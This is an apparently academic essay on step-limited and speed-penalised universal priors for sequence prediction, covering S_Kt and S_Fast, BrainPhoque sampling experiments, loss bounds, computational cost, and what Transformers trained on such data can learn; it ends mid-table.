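Letting the limit grow with n helps only in part. Suppose a program gets 10n steps to print n symbols. If some program prints a sequence in 5n steps, programs for that sequence that take on the order of n² steps eventually drop out, as the condition requires. But if the fastest program for a sequence needs n² steps, every program for it drops out. Raising the limit to n³ brings those programs back, but also lets slow programs for the first sequence keep their full weight. No single limit suits both. Filan and colleagues make a similar point about a method that Vladimir Vovk proposed in 1989, which predicts easily computed sources but requires the user to choose a time limit in advance. S_Kt adapts to each sequence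 because it compares programs with one another instead of with a fixed limit.

### Drawing the limit at random

Now suppose that each sampled program gets its own limit S, drawn at random and independently of the program. A program that needs t steps to print x then counts towards x only if S is at least t. Over many samples, the fraction of outputs that begin with x approaches

$$\sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-\ell(p)}\;P\big(S \ge t(p,x)\big)$$

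The distribution of the step limit S acts as a penalty on running time. If S is always 1,000, the probability that a program is allowed to run for a given number of steps is 1 up to 1,000 steps and 0 afterwards, which is the ordinary cutoff. If S varies, this probability falls gradually as the number of steps increases.

Suppose the step limit is 2, 4, 8 and so on, with the limit 2^i drawn with probability 2^(−i). A program that needs 1,000 steps then needs a limit of at least 1,024, or 2^10, which has probability 1/512. In general, the limit is high enough for a program that needs t steps with probability between 1/t and 2/t, so the prior is within a factor of two of S_Kt. Drawing each positive whole number t as the limit with probability 1/(t(t+1)) gives S_Kt exactly, because the probability of a limit of t or more is then 1/t.

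Schmidhuber gave a very similar procedure for S_Fast, called GUESS. It tosses a coin until heads comes up, sets the step limit to 2^i, where i is the number of tosses, and runs a program on random bits. Whenever the program reads another bit, GUESS halves the limit. The halving produces the extra factor of 2^(−ℓ) in S_Fast, and leaving it out gives S_Kt. This last result follows directly from the definitions, though neither Schmidhuber nor Filan and colleagues derive S_Kt in this way.

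The same argument works for any penalty that starts at 1, never rises and approaches zero, because each such curve is the probability that some random limit exceeds t. Every prior that multiplies 2^(−ℓ) by such a penalty is therefore an average of step-limited priors. Mixing data sets generated under three or four different limits would produce a coarse speed prior, with one drop in weight at each limit.

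The penalty on slow programs depends on how often each step limit occurs. In the convergence theorem of Grau-Moya and colleagues, the limit for the j-th sample grows without bound as j increases. The share of samples with a limit above any given t therefore approaches 1, so the penalty disappears and the data distribution approaches M. With random limits, the penalty remains because short limits stay common.

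The powers of two also divide computing time evenly among the possible limits. A limit of 2^i has probability 2^(−i), so each limit uses at most one step per sampled program on average. There are infinitely many limits, and Schmidhuber notes that the expected running time of GUESS is infinite. A practical sampler would need a maximum limit and a higher minimum, since half of all programs would otherwise have a limit of two steps.

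Such a sampler need not cost more than a fixed limit of 1,000. Let half of the programs stop after 250 steps, a quarter after 500, an eighth after 1,000, and so on up to 8,000, with the remaining 1/64 stopping after 16,000. The average limit is then exactly 1,000 steps. Programs keep these fractions of their weight under M:

| Steps needed to print x | Fixed limit of 1,000 | Random limits averaging 1,000 |
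|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1/4 |
| 4,000 | 0 | 1/16 |
| 16,000 | 0 | 1/64 |
| More than 16,000 | 0 | 0 |

For the same maximum amount of computing, the data would include some output from programs 16 times as slow. But many sequences would be shorter, because half of the programs would stop at step 250. By then, even the simple loop `+[.]` has printed only 83 symbols.

This scheme combines a gradual penalty with a final cutoff. Catt and Hutter (2020) do something similar in *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* to make the speed prior computable. For a string of n bits, they count only programs of n bits and end Schmidhuber's sum over phases at phase n². They say they cannot guarantee convergence to the full speed prior. Still, a final cutoff causes less error when a gradual penalty is already in place. Under S_Kt,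 all programs that run for more than T steps add at most 1/T in total to the weight of any string. M has no comparable computable bound.

### How the limit tightens along a sequence

As the previous section noted, a program can fill all 256 positions only if it averages fewer than four steps per symbol. The allowance is larger earlier in the sequence, because printing the k-th symbol within s steps permits an average of s/k steps per symbol. With s at 1,000, it shrinks quickly:

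| Position in the sequence | Steps allowed per symbol |
|---|---|
| 10 | 100 |
| 50 | 20 |
| 100 | 10 |
| 200 | 5 |
| 256 | 3.9 |

The 2024 data favor faster and faster programs as the position increases, so it would be misleading to say that they favor programs under some particular running time per symbol.

Steps that a program takes before printing its first symbol also count toward the limit. A program that spends 500 of its 1,000 steps preparing a table in memory has 500 left for printing, so it must average fewer than two steps per symbol to reach position 256. In BrainPhoque, changing a cell and printing it takes at least two steps.

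Under S_Kt, by contrast, if one program takes three steps per symbol and another takes six, speed gives the faster one a constant factor of two in weight. Both programs lose weight in the same proportion as the sequence gets longer. Since prediction depends on relative weights, the speed penalty between them is one bit at both symbol 10 and symbol 10,000.

### A counting loop

The eight-instruction BrainPhoque program `>+[<.+>]` shows how the cutoff affects a simple regularity. It moves right, sets the cell there to 1 and opens a loop. Each pass through the loop moves left, prints the cell there, adds one to it and moves right again. The cell on the right always holds 1, so the loop never ends. The program prints the numbers from 0 to 16 in order, then starts again at 0.

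At the end of each pass through a loop, BrainPhoque returns to the opening bracket and evaluates it again, so a pass takes six steps: the opening bracket, left, print, increment, right and the closing bracket. The first symbol appears at step 5, the second at step 11, and the k-th at step 6k − 1. The 166th appears at step 995, but the 167th would need step 1,001, which is past the limit, so the program outputs only 166 symbols.

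A longer program can print the same sequence faster by unrolling the loop, which means repeating the print and increment instructions inside it, as in `>+[<.+.+>]`. The moves and brackets then run once for every two symbols instead of once for each symbol. Each added pair of instructions divides the program's weight by 7², or 49.

| Print-increment pairs | Instructions | Weight relative to the shortest version | Steps per symbol | Symbols printed within 1,000 steps |
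|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 1 | 6 | 166 |
| 2 | 10 | 1/49 | 4 | 250 |
| 3 | 12 | 1/2,401 | 3.3 | 256, the last at step 855 |
| 4 | 14 | 1/117,649 | 3 | 256, the last at step 767 |

Among these four programs, the eight-instruction one provides nearly all of the weight up to position 166, the ten-instruction one from 167 to 250, and the twelve-instruction one for the last six symbols. All of them predict the same next symbol. The counting pattern remains in the prior, but by the end of the sequence the step limit has reduced its weight to about 1/2,401 of what it would otherwise be. This is a penalty of about 11 bits relative to sequences whose shortest programs finish in time.

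At position 256, the shortest version has run for 1,535 steps and the twelve-instruction version for 855, so the speed penalty in S_Kt favors the longer program by a factor of 1.8. The shorter program still outweighs it by about 1,340 to 1. A speed prior would therefore still favor the short, slower loop long after the cutoff has excluded it.

Unrolling works here because most of the time goes into overhead. Each symbol takes two steps, one to print and one to increment, and each pass through the loop adds four steps for moves and brackets. With k print-increment pairs in the loop, the program takes 2 + 4/k steps per symbol. To reach position 256, it must average about 3.9 steps per symbol or fewer, so k must be at least three.

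Unrolling would not help a sequence that needs five steps of actual work per symbol. Even without overhead, its programs would stop after 200 symbols unless someone found a better method of computing it. If a faster implementation exists, the cutoff reduces the sequence's weight according to that implementation's extra length. Otherwise, the rest of the sequence never appears in the data. The counting sequence would be cut short in this way only with a much lower limit, because its consecutive symbols differ and printing 256 of them takes at least 511 steps.

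The distinction is less sharp in a finite training run. BrainPhoque draws the eight-instruction program with a probability of one in 5.8 million, so the 64 million training sequences of the 2024 experiments would include it about 11 times. It draws the twelve-instruction version with a probability of one in 13.8 billion, so the chance that the run includes it at all is about 1 in 200. The prior gives the last symbols of this sequence a small positive weight, but these four programs would probably never produce them in the training data.

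Other programs also print the counting sequence, and many come in matching slow and fast versions. Keeping the constant 1 in the first cell, as in `+[>.+<]`, saves one instruction in every row of the table and leaves the factor of 2,401 unchanged.

Such matches are not guaranteed, so the shortest program that finishes in time may be a poor guide to a sequence's weight. Without a time limit, Levin's coding theorem rules out large discrepancies for programs that print a string and then halt. *Depth as Randomness Deficiency* explains that if many long programs together give a string a high probability, the string must also have a short program. Under a time limit, that short program might be too slow. Lu and Oliveira report that the corresponding theorem for K^t holds under a strong assumption about replacing randomised algorithms with deterministic ones. Other standard results have the same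 problem. Without time limits, the complexity of two strings together is close to the complexity of the first plus that of the second given the first. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira, 2026) points out that this does not hold in general for the time-bounded versions.

### How much depends on the machine

The 11-bit figure depends on how BrainPhoque handles a closing bracket. Most versions of the language it comes from test the current cell at the closing bracket and, if it isn't 0, jump straight back into the loop. Grau-Moya and colleagues made BrainPhoque always jump back to the opening bracket because that is simpler. With the usual rule, each pass of the counting loop would take one step fewer, because it wouldn't evaluate the opening bracket again. The eight-instruction program would then take five steps per symbol and print 200 symbols before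 the limit. Two print-increment pairs would be enough to reach position 256, at step 896. Finishing in time would take under 6 extra bits instead of 11, although the program text and the sequence are the same.

According to *Depth as Randomness Deficiency*, switching to a different universal Turing machine changes a program's length by at most a constant and its running time by at most a logarithmic factor. Suppose that factor raises a program's running time from 200 steps on one machine to about 1,500 on another. Ignoring the change in length, the program's weight under S_Kt falls to roughly an eighth of what it was. A cutoff at 1,000 steps keeps the program's full weight on the first machine but reduces it to zero on the second.

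A higher limit can compensate for this. Under Lu and Oliveira's definitions, a suitably efficient universal machine can reproduce anything another machine prints in s steps within c·s·log s steps, using a program at most c bits longer, where c depends on the other machine. For s = 1,000, that limit is about 10,000c steps.

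## What a speed penalty costs in prediction

The universal prior has the same error bound for slow and fast sources with equally short descriptions. A prior that penalises running time cannot fully keep this guarantee. Its bound is slightly worse for sources that are quick to compute. For slow sources, how much worse it is depends on whether the penalty is gradual or a cutoff.

### The bound for S_Kt

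Filan and colleagues proved a loss bound for S_Kt, the prior that divides each program's weight by its running time. It covers any source μ whose probabilities some program can compute, at least to within a constant factor, in polynomial time (a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the string's length). At each position the predictor guesses a symbol and incurs a loss between 0 and 1, for instance 1 for a wrong guess and 0 for a right one. Write L_μ for the expected total loss over n symbols of a predictor that knows μ, and L_S for that of a predictor using S_Kt. Then

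$$L_S - L_\mu \;\le\; 2D_n + 2\sqrt{L_\mu D_n}, \qquad D_n = O(\log n)$$

Here D_n is the expected extra log-loss, in nats, that S_Kt incurs over n symbols compared with μ. For M, the corresponding extra log-loss is at most K(μ) ln 2 for any n. For S_Kt, it may keep growing, but no faster than log n. Since L_μ is at most n, the extra loss is at most of order √(n log n), so the extra loss per symbol goes to zero.

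For the coin that lands on 1 in 70% of tosses, a predictor that knows the bias always guesses 1 and makes about 3,000 errors in 10,000 tosses. If D_n is 50 after those 10,000 tosses, the theorem allows up to 875 extra errors, or almost 9% of the tosses. If D_n has risen to 60 after a million tosses, the theorem allows up to about 8,600 extra errors, or under 1% of the tosses.

The bound is much tighter for deterministic sequences, because a predictor that uses the true rule makes no errors and the square-root term disappears. Jan Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), gives the limit for M as about 1.4 errors per bit of a program that prints the sequence. For S_Kt, the same calculation gives 1.4 times the program's Kt score, which is its length in bits plus the logarithm of its running time. If a 100-bit program prints n symbols in n² steps, M makes at most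 139 errors on a sequence of any length, while S_Kt makes at most 166 in the first thousand symbols and 194 in the first million.

The theorem covers only polynomial time, but the penalty is also finite for slower rules. If a deterministic rule takes about 2^√n steps to print n symbols, the bound on prediction errors is roughly 1.4√n plus a constant, a vanishing share of the sequence as n grows. If it takes 2^n steps, the bound exceeds n, so it guarantees nothing.

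The proof constructs a machine that turns program bits into samples from μ. The machine assigns each string an interval between 0 and 1 whose width is the string's probability under μ, and it reads its program as the binary digits of a point in that range. Once the digits place the point inside the interval for the output so far plus one more symbol, the machine prints that symbol. A string x then has a program of roughly −log₂ μ(x) bits, so the length penalty alone gives x a weight within a constant factor of μ(x).

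The machine computes two probabilities for each bit it prints, each in polynomial time, so the whole run takes polynomial time for a typical string. After dividing by the running time, the probability of x is still at least μ(x) divided by some polynomial in n. The logarithm of a polynomial grows like log n, so D_n grows at most like log n. A general inequality for Bayesian predictors then turns this bound on D_n into the bound on loss.

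### The open case for S_Fast

Schmidhuber's S_Fast counts program length twice. For a deterministic sequence this adds only a constant, because the program has a fixed length. Filan and colleagues show that S_Fast also makes only logarithmically many errors on sequences computable in polynomial time.

Random sources are harder because the program has to supply new random bits throughout the sequence. Printing 1,000 fair coin tosses takes about 1,000 program bits, and S_Fast penalises them as if there were 2,000. The same proof then gives a D_n that can grow in proportion to n, which would allow an error at every position. Schmidhuber's own guarantee, restated in *The New AI*, applies when the data come from a prior that S_Fast dominates, meaning that S_Fast gives every string at least a fixed fraction of the weight that prior gives it.

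Filan and colleagues suspect that their bound for stochastic sources fails for S_Fast, but they left the question open, and no later paper appears to have settled it. An example from Grau-Moya and colleagues supports this suspicion. If each program has weight 4^(−length), which is S_Fast without the division by time, then on fair coin tosses the prior infinitely often assigns a probability below 1/3 to the bit that occurs.

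This evidence is weaker than it looks, because part of the shortfall may be missing weight, which does not make a predictor guess the wrong symbol. For example, suppose a program copies its remaining input to the output. Under 4^(−length), each further bit divides the program's weight by four, so 0 and 1 get 1/4 each and half of the weight is missing. Normalising brings both back to 1/2.

### How long the priors take to compute

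S_Kt has the better guarantee but takes longer to compute. Filan and colleagues approximate both priors by running the phases of FAST, Schmidhuber's search through all programs, until the remaining phases can add only a small fraction of the total. For S_Fast, the weight missing after k phases is at most 2^(−k), so about 2n phases are enough for a string of n bits. The total time is exponential in n.

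For S_Kt the missing weight might be as large as 2/(k+1), because long programs that run quickly still have some weight. The number of phases is then exponential in n, and each phase takes about twice as long as the one before, so the total time is doubly exponential. A 20-bit string requires around 40 phases for S_Fast and more than a million for S_Kt.

Neither S_Fast nor S_Kt can be approximated to within a small relative error in polynomial time. This follows from a timed version of Putnam's argument. A sequence built to defeat a polynomial-time approximation would be computable in polynomial time, but the predictor should make only logarithmically many errors on such sequences. Approximation is faster along sequences computable in polynomial time, taking polynomial time for S_Fast and exponential time for S_Kt.

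Even a cleverer design can't avoid the problem entirely. In *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) note that for any computable predictor, another predictor with about the same running time can beat it by an unlimited margin. Adding that predictor to the mixture fixes only that case. Adding many makes the mixture far slower, and another predictor can still beat it.

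Sampling programs with a step limit takes little compute by comparison. Generating the 64 million training sequences in the 2024 experiments took at most 64 billion machine steps. The step-limited prior also has a slightly better guarantee than S_Kt for sequences within the limit. If an ℓ-bit program prints the whole sequence within the limit, the prior's total log-loss is at most ℓ bits, with nothing added for running time. Past the limit, that program gives no bound on the loss.

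### A rule that runs past the limit

Suppose a 60-bit program prints a sequence over BrainPhoque's 17 symbols and takes ten steps per symbol. It needs 2,560 steps to print 256 symbols, so a limit of 1,000 steps stops it after 100 symbols. Suppose also that no faster program predicts the symbols better than chance, and that the machine can output a symbol stored in its program in two steps. Each stored symbol adds about 4.09 bits (log₂ 17) to the program.

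To print all 256 symbols within 1,000 steps, a program has to follow the rule for the first 61, which takes 610 steps, and copy the other 195 from storage in the remaining 390. If it followed the rule for the first 100, it would have no steps left to copy the rest. Apart from a few bits that tell it when to switch, the program needs 60 bits for the rule and 195 × 4.09 bits for the stored symbols, or about 857 bits in total.

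The main experiments trained networks towards the normalised predictor, which does somewhat better than this figure suggests. After symbol 100, the only programs still printing are ones that store the next symbol, and they give all 17 possible symbols equal weight. The predictor's loss is therefore 4.09 bits on each of the last 156 symbols, or 638 bits in total.

| Predictor | Log-loss over 256 symbols |
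|---|---|
| Universal prior M | At most 60 bits |
| S_Kt | At most 71 bits |
| S_Fast | At most 131 bits |
| Limit of 1,000 steps, normalised | 638 bits, plus at most 60 for the first 100 symbols |
| Limit of 3,000 steps | At most 60 bits |
| Uniform guessing throughout | 1,046 bits |

S_Kt penalizes the rule's running time by only about 11 bits (log₂ 2,560 ≈ 11.3). The cutoff's penalty is more than 50 times as large.

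A fast program that approximates the correct rule can recover part of the loss. Suppose such a program got 90% of the symbols right, with its errors spread evenly over the other 16 symbols. Once the predictor had switched to it, the loss would be 0.87 bits per symbol, or about 136 bits for the last 156 symbols. The predictor would then keep using a rule that is wrong one time in ten, and more data of the same kind would not lead it to the correct one.

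The length of the shortest program that finishes in time depends on the step budget. In this example it is 1,046 bits with 512 steps, 857 with 1,000, 346 with 2,000 and 60 with 2,560. *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (Herrmann and Schmidhuber, 2026) studies curves of program length against step budget. A string is "logically deep" if its curve still drops substantially at very large budgets, and a step limit harms prediction most on these strings.

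How common these drops are depends on where the data come from. Herrmann and Schmidhuber show that for strings drawn from the universal prior, the chance of a further drop shrinks exponentially with the time since the last one. For strings drawn from the speed prior, that chance is close to zero. They warn that this result depends partly on the enormous time scale they use, and that the contrast would be milder at realistic running times. Still, someone who expects the world to resemble a speed prior would lose little from a cutoff, while someone who expects some useful rules to take a lot of computation may lose a great deal.

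### What comes back when the limit rises

Raising the limits on steps (s), program length (L) and output length (n) without bound recovers M and its guarantee for every source that a computer can describe, but it also readmits every slow hypothesis. In the example, a limit of 2,560 steps readmits the 60-bit rule, along with every other program of up to L bits that prints the sequence in that time, whatever else it computes. This matters for safety because a cutoff meant to exclude certain slow programs also excludes correct hypotheses that are slow to compute.

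Under S_Kt, a hypothesis that needs a million steps loses 20 bits of weight because of its running time. If it is the true rule, the predictor may incur those same 20 bits as extra log-loss. This penalty is small, so S_Kt does little harm to prediction, but it also hardly suppresses a slow hypothesis that is 20 bits shorter than its rivals. A cutoff can remove the hypothesis completely, but then the predictor can't learn it if it is true.

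Any step limit s computed from program length will cut off some programs that would have finished. This is because the longest running time of a halting k-bit program, called the busy beaver number BB(k), grows faster than any computable function of k.

### Predictors that never agree

The exact step limit may still matter as data accumulate. A similar concern arises about the choice of machine for the universal prior M. Its defenders reply that predictions from two universal priors converge with probability one, although exceptional sequences exist. When critics object that no computer can calculate M, the defenders reply that computable approximations exist. Neth (2022) argues in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* that the two replies don't work together, because computable approximations need not converge.

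By Putnam's argument, every computable probability measure gives probability zero to some computable sequence. Even two approximations based on the same universal machine may rule out different sequences. Neth combines this with a theorem by Nielsen and Stewart. Under this theorem, a prior that gives positive probability to something another prior rules out must also give positive probability to polarisation, in which shared evidence drives the two towards maximal disagreement. Sterkenburg draws a similar conclusion about approximations that cap the number of computation steps.

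Suppose one predictor allows programs 10n steps to print n symbols and another allows 20n. The true rule takes 15n steps, and no faster program predicts the data. With enough data, the predictor with the higher limit becomes nearly certain of the rule. The one with the lower limit never learns to predict the data, however much it is given, because its prior gives the rule no weight.

Neth considers the reply that an approximation is only a tool for estimating one's real probabilities, which are those of M. He doubts that any physical system could have such probabilities. The reply seems even weaker for a network trained on step-limited data, because that data contains nothing about the symbols the sampled programs would have printed after the limit.

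One could also require all acceptable approximations to rule out the same sequences. That would restore agreement, but as Neth points out, it assumes in advance that those sequences won't occur. Setting a step limit involves a similar assumption about how much computation the data need. The sequences in the 2024 experiments had only 256 symbols, so eventual convergence did not matter. In practice, whether a limit is high enough depends on how many steps per symbol the rules worth learning take. If they take ten, a full sequence needs 2,560 steps, so a limit of 1,000 is too low and 3,000 is enough.

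## What the trained network inherits from the step limit

A hypothesis can have weight in the step-limited prior but no influence on the trained network, because the network may be unable to compute the hypothesis's predictions. The step limit bounds the time a sampled program takes to print its sequence. It does not bound the time that exact Bayesian prediction over all such programs would take, or the time the network spends on each symbol.

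The program `+[.]`, which prints 1s forever, takes three machine steps per symbol. Predicting the next symbol exactly after a few 1s requires weighing every program that could have printed them. There are 13.8 billion sequences of exactly 12 instructions, each of which may run for 1,000 steps, and every further instruction multiplies the work by seven. The largest Transformer in the 2024 experiments performs roughly five million multiplications per symbol, a number that depends on the size of the network and not on how many steps the program took to print the symbol.

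### Why sampling is easy and prediction is hard

Drawing a sequence from the step-limited prior takes one run of one program. Prediction requires working backward from an output to the programs that might have produced it. *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* describes a brute-force method that, after seeing n bits, runs every program of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps each and predicts with the first one whose output matches. The method is simple to write down, but after 20 bits it already needs about four trillion steps.

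One can also draw random programs, keep those whose outputs begin with the observed prefix, and count how often each symbol comes next. About one draw in a million matches if the prefix has a weight of 2^(−20), and about one in a billion billion if the weight is 2^(−60).

There may be no general method that does much better. A pseudorandom generator is a program that stretches a short random seed into a much longer string that no efficient test can distinguish from coin flips. Suppose such a generator takes 300 bits of code, reads a 128-bit seed and prints a million bits within the step limit. The generator and seed together make a 428-bit program, so the exact step-limited predictor has a total log-loss of at most 428 bits. An efficient predictor loses almost a full bit on each of the million bits, because noticeably better predictions would distinguish the output from coin flips. The program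 runs quickly, and the only difficulty is finding the seed.

Whether such generators exist depends on whether there are one-way functions, which are quick to compute but infeasible to invert on typical outputs. Cryptographers can build a pseudorandom generator from any one-way function. *No Better Ways to Generate Hard NP Instances* (Impagliazzo and Levin, 1990) connects one-way functions to prediction, using the step-limited prior without its caps on program and output length. It states that an efficient algorithm can estimate the weight this prior gives to typical outputs of any unknown process that runs within the step limit, if and only if one-way functions do not exist.

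The machine can be treated as a function from program tapes to outputs, and this function is quick to compute. If it can also be inverted, as in the case without one-way functions, one can draw a random tape that would have printed the observed prefix, run it a little further and read off the next symbol. Tapes drawn this way follow the Bayesian posterior, so each symbol comes up with the right probability.

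Impagliazzo and Levin left the proof for a later version of their paper. In *Learning in Pessiland via Inductive Inference*, Hirahara and Nanashima (2023) gave what they describe as the first written proof, and showed that the resulting predictor also solves several standard learning problems. Liu and Pass (2020) had found another equivalent condition in *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity*. They showed that one-way functions exist if and only if it is hard, for random strings, to compute the length of the shortest program that prints the string within a polynomial time limit. Whether one-way functions exist was still listed as an open question in the October 2026 survey by Goldberg and colleagues.

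Limiting memory instead of time does not help. Impagliazzo and Levin note that a computer can calculate the probabilities for programs limited to S cells of memory using about the same amount of memory, but that this may take 2^S steps. Some methods avoid this calculation. *Learning with Simulators* (2026) develops a learning method that needs only approximate samples from the time-limited universal distribution, not the probability of any particular string.

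These theorems describe the limit as the step limit and sequence length grow. BrainPhoque's 1,000 steps are hardly enough for serious cryptography. Programs that contain a generator are also extremely rare. If they take 300 bits of code, they make up about 2^(−300) of the samples, so a network can fail on all of them while barely raising its average loss. But a higher step limit does add programs whose output no efficient network can predict any better than noise.

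### What an efficient predictor can learn

*Complexity-Theoretic Universal Inductive Inference* (Hirahara and Nanashima, 2025) characterises the predictable sources without assuming anything about one-way functions. It cuts a sequence into short blocks and encodes each block as a program that has limited time to run and can consult all the earlier blocks without counting them toward its length. A polynomial-time algorithm can predict the next bit accurately at all but a small fraction of positions if and only if the total length of these programs is close to the entropy of the source.

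Pseudorandom output does not meet this condition. Its entropy is at most the 128 bits of the seed, but each short block looks random even given all the earlier ones, so the code uses about one bit for each bit of output. The counting sequence from the earlier section easily meets the condition, because each symbol follows from the one before.

They also construct a single algorithm that predicts every source that any polynomial-time algorithm can predict, to the same fixed accuracy. It draws random programs, gives them the earlier blocks as input, and keeps those whose output matches the current block so far. Because the block is short, matches turn up quickly. They expect the algorithm to be too slow for practical use and leave open its relation to large language models. It still shows the most that a network of reasonable size could learn, which is the efficiently predictable part of the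 step-limited prior. The step limit alone does not determine how large that part is.

### How many layers a prediction needs

A Transformer's number of layers also limits how many dependent operations it can do in a row within a single prediction. Grau-Moya and colleagues point out that a direct approximation of the step-limited prior would need a network wide enough to run many programs in parallel and about s layers deep, one for each machine step. With s at 1,000, that is over 160 times the depth of their largest Transformer. Recurrent networks can do more operations one after another, because by the end of a sequence they have updated their memory at least 256 times in succession.

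The paper adds that a network may need far fewer layers if it can reuse patterns of computation, and cites work on finite automata, machines with a fixed set of states that change state with each symbol they read. For example, if a memory cell counts from 0 to 16 and wraps around, a thousand increments have the same effect as adding 14 once. More generally, each symbol acts as a function from states to states, and one can combine neighboring functions in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. Ten rounds reduce a thousand steps to a single function, and the combinations within each round can happen in parallel.

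*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) showed that Transformers can represent such shortcuts for every finite automaton. For the solvable automata, a large class, the number of layers does not grow with the length of the input. The paper also reports that ordinary gradient training found shortcuts, but that these were brittle on inputs unlike the training data. According to *Why Depth Matters in Parallelizable Sequence Models* (2026), no constant-depth Transformer can simulate all automata at every length unless TC⁰, roughly the problems that constant-depth circuits with counting gates can solve, equals NC¹, which allows logarithmic depth.

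The logarithmic construction needed different weights for each input length and a simplified architecture. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) set out to fix these weaknesses in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*. They proved that a Transformer with one fixed set of weights can handle any length by repeating a block of layers, if the number of repetitions grows as the logarithm of the length. They calculated that 32 layers are enough to recognise any regular language (the kind of pattern a finite automaton can check) in strings of up to 107 symbols, and 80 layers in strings of up to about 440,000. In their training experiments, the depth networks needed on hard examples also grew logarithmically.

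The results do not show that ten or so rounds of computation can replace an arbitrary program's 1,000 steps. BrainPhoque has finite memory, so each of its programs is technically a finite automaton, but its 200 cells with 17 values each have about 10^246 possible contents, and no network could store a function on that many states. The results also assume that the automaton is fixed in advance and that its inputs are visible, whereas a sequence predictor has to infer the program from its output.

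A rule can be slow to run as a BrainPhoque program but easy for a Transformer to compute, or the reverse. The short loop that generates the counting sequence takes 995 steps to output 166 symbols, while a network only has to add one to the last symbol to predict the next. A program can generate pseudorandom output quickly, but a network may never learn to predict it.

Letting a network write out intermediate results also loosens the limit on depth. In *Towards Training Transformers as a Universal Computer*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a ten-layer Transformer to execute programs in a small language called MicroPy, one local step at a time. A separate procedure erased finished intermediate work, so the amount of text the network had to read depended on the program's memory use, not its running time. The random training programs had traces of at most 128 lines, but on human-written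 programs, including binary multiplication, the network executed traces of up to 7,552 lines without a wrong token.

That limit on training programs therefore did not limit how much computation the network could do later. The task was much easier than sequence prediction in one respect, because the network could read the program. The network also had to learn only a small set of moves, all of which appear in short traces.

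### Network learning as bounded induction

The number of layers limits what a network can compute, and training selects one of the functions the network can represent. Lucius Bushnaq has argued that this selection resembles Solomonoff induction over programs with bounded time and memory. If so, a network would have something like a step limit of its own, whatever data it trained on.

Bushnaq (2025), in *From SLT to AIT*, gives equal weight to all programs of a fixed length that stay within given limits on time and memory, then updates on the data. Simple programs still dominate, because a 20-bit program can be followed by any 80 bits of padding and so accounts for 2^80 of the 2^100 programs of 100 bits. Bushnaq shows that this scheme's total log-loss is at most that of any program within the limits, plus that program's length in bits. This bound is useful if some fast program predicts the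 data well, even if the true source is slow.

He then derives a similar bound for Bayesian learning on a neural network, with a uniform prior over a bounded region of parameter settings. Instead of program length, this bound depends on the fraction of the region that behaves almost like a given good network. If one setting in a million does, the bound is about 20 bits, plus a small tolerance for each data point. Neither bound requires the test inputs to resemble the training inputs.

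The two priors can differ even though the two bounds have the same form. Bushnaq states two conjectures about how they are connected. The first is that bounded induction over programs predicts nearly as well as any given network, with a penalty for describing the architecture. He thinks something like this is true, because a universal machine can simulate a network. The second is that learning on a network does nearly as well as any given bounded program. He thinks this is false for architectures in general, because his definition of an architecture includes families of polynomials, which may be unable to simulate a computer.

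He tried to prove the second conjecture for Transformers that write out intermediate steps, but did not succeed because of a difficulty with unused parameters. A short program leaves many neurons unused, and their weights can only take values that don't disturb the computation, whereas the padding in a program can be anything. Short programs may therefore lose part of their advantage when a network has to represent them.

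An earlier outline, *Proof idea*, presented the equivalence as something that would follow once five other claims were established. A commenter objected at length that continuous parameters behave differently from a list of programs. With more data, a solution keeps getting harder to locate, at a rate that depends on the geometry of the parameter space, and the outline did not connect that rate to program length. The later post avoids part of this problem by allowing a fixed tolerance, but the equivalence remains unproved.

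Both versions also describe Bayesian learning, while actual training uses gradient descent. Bushnaq regards gradient descent as a low-compute approximation of Bayesian learning that fails in known cases, such as learning whether an unknown subset of the input bits contains an even number of 1s.

Even if both conjectures were true, the time limit in this argument would apply to the computation the network uses to make a prediction. Raising the step limit on the training programs from 1,000 to a million would not change that time limit. Arguments about deception in the trained network concern the limit on the network's own computation, so the step limit on the data is at most indirect evidence for them.

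### What existing experiments measure

In 2025, an informal one-week project tested how well language models predict program outputs without being trained on them. It used 10,000 sequences of 0s and 1s from an adapted version of Grau-Moya and colleagues' sampler. The language models were GPT-2 models of several sizes, which OpenAI had trained on web text. They received the sequences as comma-separated digits, and the project rescaled their probabilities for 0 and 1 to add up to one. The project compared them with a Transformer trained on program outputs for 52,000 steps, about a tenth of the training in 2024, and with simple statistical models, fitted to another 10,000 sequences, that predict each symbol from the last few.

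The specially trained Transformer had the lowest average loss, but not by much. All the Transformers, including every GPT-2 model, clearly beat the simple statistical models. Larger GPT-2 models were not consistently better than smaller ones, though they seemed slightly better on long sequences.

GPT-2 never saw data with a step limit on programs, so its results cannot reflect one. It still came close to the specially trained Transformer, which suggests that average loss on such data mostly measures the ability to continue simple patterns. Most of the sequences were also short, so early positions have the most influence on the average. The specially trained Transformer did surprisingly badly at late positions, where the step limit removes the most programs, but it had so little training that it is hard to say why.

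None of these experiments measures whether a network prefers fast programs. Grau-Moya and colleagues report their main results for a single step limit. Bloem varied the step limit only together with the limits on memory and program length, and tested the networks on other kinds of data.

A network may also not reproduce the cutoff exactly. It can learn what to predict past the end of a sequence only from other sequences with the same prefix, and for long prefixes there may be almost none. Only a handful of the 64 million training sequences would continue a count past symbol 166. A network that has learned to add one will probably keep counting anyway. For the counting sequence, this matches the step-limited prior, because faster versions of the loop make the same prediction. If a rule has no faster version, the prior drops it at the limit, but the network might keep applying it.

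### A direct test

A direct test would train identical networks, starting from the same weights, on data from the same sampled programs. The experimenter would stop the programs after 1,000 steps for one network, 2,000 for another and 4,000 for a third. Raising the limit produces more long sequences, so the experimenter would have to discard some of them to give each network the same number of symbols at each position.

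The test prefixes would come from pairs of programs, one short and slow, the other longer and fast. Both print the same prefix and then different symbols. Suppose the slow program is two instructions shorter, which gives it 49 times the weight on BrainPhoque. If no other program matters, exact prediction under each prior would give the slow program's symbol these probabilities:

| Steps to the next symbol (slow, fast) | Limit of 1,000 | Limit of 2,000 | Limit of 4,000 | S_Kt |
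|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800, 200 | 98% | 98% | 98% | 92% |
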